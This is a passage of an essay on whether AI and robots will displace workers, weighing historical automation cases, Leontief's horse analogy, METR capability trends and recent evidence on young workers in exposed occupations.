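Driver employment has followed the demand for freight. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.6 million heavy-truck drivers in 2014 and about 2.07 million in 2024, not including the self-employed. Trucking companies cut jobs after 2022, when the pandemic's boom in shipping ended. No driverless truck had yet carried commercial freight on a public highway, so automation can't explain the start of the decline. Since 2025 the federal government has restricted some immigrants' access to commercial licenses, which will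 make later figures harder to interpret.

The forecast for 2030 could still come true, but the numbers would have to change extremely fast. If they do, the two groups in Viscelli's estimate would probably fare differently. Large companies that haul full trailers have often lost the equivalent of about 90 percent of their drivers in a year, so they could automate without layoffs by hiring fewer beginners. Drivers for the parcel and freight companies tend to stay for decades because the pay is good, so they would have the most to lose from a layoff. Many of them belong to the Teamsters, who could bargain for the kind of guarantee that dockworkers won.

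## Do the conditions that eased past transitions hold for AI and robots?

Job and pay guarantees protected many dockworkers when containers arrived. Most workers in earlier transitions had no such guarantees, so they depended on other conditions. Buyers might want much more of a product once it got cheaper. The machine might take decades to spread, or take over only part of the job. Other employers nearby might be hiring. The table lists these four conditions and the results for seven cases. The column for total jobs uses the widest group with decent evidence, which may be a country, an industry or a town.

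| Case | Did demand keep up? | Years to spread | Tasks replaced | Other work nearby | Total jobs | Incumbents | Entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand spinning, Britain | No | About 60 | Nearly all | Scarce outside textile districts | Grew nationally, but women lost work | Many lost winter income | Few openings for village women |
| Threshing, England | Probably not | About 45 | One winter task | Mainly near factory towns | Winter unemployment about 2 points higher | Lost winter work | Little evidence |
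| Tractors, US | No | Over 40 | Pulling, animal care | Good in booms, poor in the 1930s | Grew nationally, fell on farms | Older and hired workers lost out | Mixed |
| Bootmaking, England | Yes, helped by population growth | About 50 | Most craft tasks, one by one | Mostly in two counties | Level in the industry | Men mostly stayed, women probably did worse | Few craft openings, more in factories |
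| Telephone switching, US | Dialing added little | 59 nationally, one night locally | Most local calls | Offices and restaurants hiring | No clear fall in most towns | More likely to stop work or earn less | Mostly found other work |
| Factory robots | Varied by country | Over 40, unfinished | Welding, painting, lifting | Good in Germany, weaker in US car towns | Fell in exposed US and Chinese areas, not in Germany | Safe in Germany, not in Denmark | Fewer factory openings |
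| Containers, Britain | No | About 10 | Nearly all handling of loose cargo | Scarce near the old docks | Fell in port districts | Kept jobs until 1989 | Few openings |

The availability of other work nearby best fits the results for people entering the workforce. When American towns switched to dial telephones, most young women still found jobs because offices and restaurants were hiring. In Germany, business services grew while factories hired fewer young people. The daughters of English spinners, by contrast, often lived in villages with little other work in winter.

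The effect on people already doing the job depended more on how quickly the machine reached their own workplace than on how quickly it spread nationally. National figures can mislead because a telephone operator could lose her switchboard overnight. Men who made boots by hand in England mostly had time to retire. British dockworkers had only about ten years, and they stayed in work because their employers were not allowed to dismiss them.

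Demand mattered less than one might expect from Bessen's formula. Bootmaking is the only case where sales clearly kept pace with productivity, and a shoemaker's son in Devon still had to move across the country to benefit. The deepest local losses came where machines took over nearly the whole job, as in spinning and the handling of loose cargo.

These patterns are plausible, but seven cases can't establish them. If three cases ended well and four badly, a yes-or-no feature assigned by coin toss would have a 16 in 128 chance, or one in eight, of sorting them with at most one mistake, counting either answer as the sign of a good outcome. With five such features, the chance that at least one would look like a good predictor is 1 − (7/8)^5, or about 49 percent. The cases also aren't independent, because spinning machines and threshing machines took winter work from the same rural families within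 a few decades. And whether bootmaking "ended well" depends on whether one looks at Devon or Leicestershire.

### Analogies that people choose for their endings

People who choose a historical analogy usually know how it turned out. In *Don't Panic*, a paper for a free-market think tank, Higgins (2026) uses farming and cars to reassure readers about AI. American car makers employed 175,000 people in 1917 and employ just under a million today, and leatherworkers who had made bridles could make car seats. But the car was a new product, so we would expect employment in car making to grow. The car displaced grooms, carriage makers and harness makers, and a count of car workers leaves most of them out. Higgins also reports that American manufacturing employment fell from 19.5 million in 1979 to 12.5 million in 2026 while output rose substantially, which could support a much gloomier conclusion.

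Pessimists also choose cases that suit their argument. The Luddites are famous because they smashed textile machines, while hardly anyone mentions the English tailors who used sewing machines for twenty years without much change to their trade. Researchers studied most of the seven cases in the table because a machine worked well and many people lost jobs, so together the cases probably overstate how often new machines hurt workers, whereas popular lists of reassuring examples understate it.

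Historians have also tended to forget some of the workers who lost out, above all the hand spinners. Schneider and Vipond describe a "tradition of minimizing the elimination of female-dominated occupations". Women did the work in hand spinning, boot binding and telephone switching, and there is little evidence about individual spinners or binders. Most popular accounts omit hand spinners, the largest group of displaced workers in the table.

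A better method is to choose the industries before knowing what happened to them. Schneider and Vipond summarize two attempts to do this. Jeremy Atack, Robert Margo and Paul Rhode used a US government survey from the 1890s that compared hand and machine production across many industries, and found that mechanization both destroyed and created jobs. Leonid Kogan and his co-authors matched American patents to administrative records and found lower wages and fewer jobs in the industries most exposed to new technology. Neither result supports the general rule that affected workers end up better off.

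### Hurst's four questions

Asking the same questions of every technology makes it harder to pick a convenient precedent. In the 2026 talk that Chicago Booth describes, Erik Hurst proposed four:

- Does the technology complement workers or substitute for them?
- If it displaces them, can they use their skills elsewhere?
- What stands between them and the growing industries?
- How fast is it moving?

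Hurst thinks displaced American farmers could move into manufacturing because the gap in skills was small and the timing was good. That is a fair description of the century as a whole, but census evidence on individuals suggests that hired farmhands fared less well, and in the early 1930s people were moving back to farms. Hurst's example of barriers to such moves is the decline of American manufacturing over the past 25 years. About 2 million men left the workforce, mostly outside recessions, and no neighboring industry could absorb them.

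AI is hard to classify on the first question because the answer keeps changing. A program that drafts a lawyer's letters this year may handle the whole correspondence next year. Machines also helped hand-loom weavers before ruining them, but the good years lasted about two decades.

The list leaves out bargaining power, which mattered a great deal on the docks. It also mostly concerns people who already have jobs. An 18-year-old has few skills to transfer and can be harmed by a technology even if it displaces no current workers.

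Schneider and Vipond recommend looking further back for precedents than most economists do. Data on the past fifty years are better, but the main technology of that period was the early computer, which in their view mostly helped workers rather than replacing them. If AI does replace workers on a large scale, those decades are the wrong comparison. The older cases are also the only complete ones, so historians can trace what eventually happened to the workers, their children and their towns.

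Those are good reasons to study the Industrial Revolution, but its machines replaced muscle and dexterity, while AI replaces thinking. Schneider and Vipond see a similarity, because in both periods machines take over a basic human ability. However, people who lost manual work could eventually move into jobs that relied on their minds, and it is much less clear where people who lose mental work can go.

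### Are workers like horses?

In 1982, Wassily Leontief wrote that past experience was no longer a reliable guide because machines were taking over the functions of the human nervous system as well as muscle (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2016). In a chapter published the next year, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, he explained that people had to control steam engines and factory machinery. As the machinery became more complex, those people's minds became more valuable, and wages rose for two centuries. Once computers also control the machines, Leontief argued, human labor will lose its importance just as horses did when farmers bought tractors.

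The history of horses shows the risk of relying on long trends. Brynjolfsson and McAfee write in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as railroads replaced stagecoaches. By 1960 only 3 million were left. An observer in 1900 could have cited the previous sixty years of growth as proof that engines would not replace horses.

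Leontief also considered whether lower wages could save jobs. He compared a pay cut to cutting a horse's oats, which might delay the purchase of a tractor but wouldn't prevent it, because tractors keep improving and a horse needs a minimum amount of food.

Economists often reply with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, there are only so many of them, so it makes sense to use them where their lead is largest and leave the rest to people. This is a good argument that people will have something to do, but it doesn't guarantee decent pay. If a machine can do an hour of a person's work for $3, no employer will pay the person much more than $3 for that hour. In 1950 horses could still do plenty of farm tasks, but those tasks were worth less than the horses' keep. On this argument, wages hold up only while machines are scarce or expensive, or while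 there are valuable tasks they can't do.

Another reply is that people can learn. Leontief himself wrote in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) that "human beings are not horses; they can reason". After telephone companies installed mechanical switches, young women became typists instead, which was work the switches couldn't do. If a machine can learn the new task before a person can retrain, the ability to learn no longer protects that person's job. In 1983 Leontief thought creative imagination was the only human faculty that machines could never replace. In 2015 Brynjolfsson and McAfee expected people to keep their lead in common sense, new ideas and physical dexterity for at least another decade. That decade is over, and people have kept more of their lead in dexterity than in the other two.

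Brynjolfsson and McAfee put more weight on customers who want to deal with a person, such as a coach, a therapist or a familiar bartender. This argument holds even if machines can do the tasks, because the customer is paying for the human being. The number of jobs this preference protects is harder to estimate. Demand for handmade boots kept older bootmakers in work but drew few young men into the craft. Customers also need an income to pay for these services.

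Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace them, but most people own very little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorest half of the population has generally held little more than 5 percent of all wealth. If machines did all the work and the income went to their owners in proportion to wealth, people in the poorer half would receive on average about a tenth of the average income. Governments could spread ownership more widely, as Alaska does by paying residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2014 that dividend was $1,884, which is too little to live on.

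In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues modeled what happens if nobody redistributes the gains from smart machines. Under some conditions, the machines reduce workers' incomes so much that demand for the machines' output falls. Redistribution aimed at particular skill groups and generations prevents this in the model, but blunter policies, such as requiring technology to be open source, can make things worse.

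People, unlike horses, can vote and revolt. Leontief accepted this, remarking that horses would have fared differently if they could have joined a political party. He wanted governments to shorten working hours and supplement wages with income from outside the labor market, since raising hourly pay to make up for a shorter week would only speed up automation. Most British workers had no vote during the Industrial Revolution, the worst precedent, so workers who can vote today are better placed in this respect.

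Workers' other source of power is their ability to stop work, and machines weaken it. Dockworkers won guarantees because nobody else could unload the ships. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, warns that AI designed to imitate people reduces workers' economic and political bargaining power by making them easier to replace. In any case, the replies about assets and votes suggest only that people could live well without wages. Leontief's main point was about jobs, and the replies don't show that people would still have them.

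### AI's abilities and its adoption

None of the machines in the table improved as fast as AI is improving now. The non-profit METR measures progress by what it calls a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people and AI models attempt the same tasks, mostly in software, and METR fits a curve to the models' success rate. In simplified form,

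P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, and b is how steeply success declines on longer tasks. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. An employer usually wants better odds than that. If b is 1, the model succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 they were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold during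 a two-year retraining course.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

AI with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do three days of an employee's work. METR points out that its human times come from people new to the task, who are slower than an employee who knows the project. The tasks are also mostly in software and unusually tidy, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress has sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

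Models do much worse on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's results with the length of tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and the gap was growing. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models did better at this than those of a year earlier, though, so their judgment is improving too.

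These are all measures of capability, but a machine affects jobs only when employers adopt it. The first small tractor went on sale in 1913, and 27 years later fewer than a quarter of American farms had one. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46 percent of American adults were using language models at work by mid-2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release. AI was easier to adopt because most offices already had computers and an internet connection, whereas to replace operators AT&T had to rewire every exchange and teach the public to dial.

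But using a chatbot to help with an email is very different from giving it a whole job. *Is This Time Different?*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, concludes that fully adopting a new technology still takes decades. That may be right for AI in hospitals or courts, where mistakes are serious and someone must answer for them. It is a riskier assumption for work that is received and delivered by computer, because a company can switch to a better model in an afternoon.

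Even ten years would be fast compared with the cases in the table. If careers last forty years, retirement alone could account for a cut of about 25 percent in that time, but only if employers hired nobody. A deeper cut would require people to move or lose their jobs.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

So far, AI seems to be affecting hiring more than existing jobs. The most influential evidence comes from the records of ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, which researchers can use to track employment by age and occupation each month. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 16 percent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. Experienced workers in the same occupations saw no such decline.

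*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Smith, 2026) presents the main results of the study's August 2026 revision. Young workers' employment in highly exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of people their age in less exposed ones, compared with 15 percent lower a year earlier. For example, if both groups had started at 100 and the less exposed group had grown to 110, the exposed group would be at about 89, a fall of 11 percent rather than 19.

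Several details suggest that AI is contributing to the gap. The gap kept widening well after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly assists. Young people have lost ground in work that relies on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in work learned through practice. Most of the adjustment came from employers hiring fewer young people, as it did in German factories with robots.

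The researchers say they can't yet tell how much of this AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it emerged before AI was in wide use, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. After they improved their data processing, the estimates that account for firms' overall hiring became more sensitive to the choice of method. That is a serious weakness, because a company that cuts all recruitment for ordinary business reasons will also hire fewer young people.

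Research from France has produced similar findings. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) found that since late 2022 permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations whose tasks AI can most easily do or assist. Fewer people were also leaving their jobs. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms.

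Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found little sign of harm. They used a monthly government survey to study unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left college. Unemployment in this group is always nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers. They found no spike, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two points higher when it included graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching for one, but this broader rate hadn't increased either.

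These results can all be right. If a graduate who would once have become a programmer now works in a shop, employment in an exposed occupation falls but unemployment does not rise. The harm would then show up in graduates' pay and careers, possibly only after several years. The government survey also includes few recent graduates in any month, so it could miss a modest rise in unemployment among them. Fairlie and Wu list several other studies on each side.

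Few American workers say they have lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6 percent said they had got a job that did not exist before AI, and 9 percent credited AI with a promotion. Three percent of the sample is fewer than 40 people, and workers don't always know why they were laid off. The answers also don't count jobs that employers never advertised.

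As of the summer of 2026, there is no good evidence that AI has reduced total employment. But there is fairly good evidence that young people are doing worse in occupations exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible cause. The models have improved considerably since those data were collected, so the data are better evidence about the start of the transition than about its later stages.

### What is different about physical work?

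AI can spread through offices without anyone building a new machine for each worker, but every robot has to be built. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots worldwide in 2024. If each did the work of three people, which is a generous assumption, a year's production would replace about 1.6 million workers, or roughly one in every 2,000 people in the world's workforce. Production could grow quickly, and if it doubled every two years, factories would be making about 17 million robots a year after a decade. But that growth would show up in factory orders years before robots reached most of the affected workers' workplaces.

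Cost also limits which jobs robots can take. For example, a robot that costs $100,000, lasts five years and needs $15,000 of maintenance a year would cost $35,000 a year altogether. If it covered two shifts at a person's speed, it would replace each worker for $17,500 a year, and few wages are lower than that. At 40 percent of a person's speed, the cost per worker replaced would be $43,750, and many employers would keep their staff. Better software could therefore make the same hardware worth buying even if its price didn't fall. It could also speed up robots that employers already own, whereas threshing machines never got faster after farmers bought them.

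Reliability has a surprisingly large effect on how many people a robot replaces. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 picks in an eight-hour shift and a person needs five minutes to sort out each failure:

| Success rate | Failures per shift | Time spent on them | Robots one person can look after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 500 minutes | Fewer than one |
| 99% | 10 | 50 minutes | 9 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 5 minutes | 96 |

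A language model can often redo a faulty draft easily, but a robot can't undo dropping a glass jar. A robot that succeeds 90 percent of the time saves no labor. Raising the success rate from 99 to 99.9 percent, however, cuts the number of people needed to attend the robots by about nine-tenths. Employment could therefore hold up for years as robots improve, then fall quickly.

There is little comparable evidence on how fast robots are improving. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers software, other computer tasks and self-driving, which is the closest METR's research comes to physical work. METR found exponential progress outside software too, but from very different starting points, and it expects time horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A 27-hour horizon in software therefore can't be used to estimate the horizon for plumbing.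 Driverless trucks still carry a tiny share of American freight.

Many robots also need a building designed around them. Amazon is using a new warehouse as its model for holding down hiring, and container ships needed new cranes, yards and sometimes new ports. Rebuilding usually slows adoption because owners wait until old equipment wears out, but containers spread quickly because they saved so much labor. Makers of humanoid robots hope to avoid rebuilding with machines that fit into places built for people, though the humanoids at work so far mostly repeat a single task.

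Safety rules also slow the adoption of robots. Factories have traditionally kept robot arms behind fences, and cutting the power makes a fixed arm stop. A two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone, so the usual emergency stop is not enough. In 2025 the international standards body ISO was still drafting safety requirements for robots that have to balance. Until these robots can work safely among people, employers will have to keep them in separate areas, which rules out most kitchens, hospital wards and building sites.

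Workers in physical jobs may also face more competition from other people. If AI sharply reduced office hiring, more young people would apply for work in warehouses, restaurants and construction, and wages there would tend to fall. Lower wages would make robots a worse investment and delay their adoption, as Leontief expected when he wrote about cutting the horse's oats. A warehouse worker could then lose pay because of AI long before a robot could do the job.
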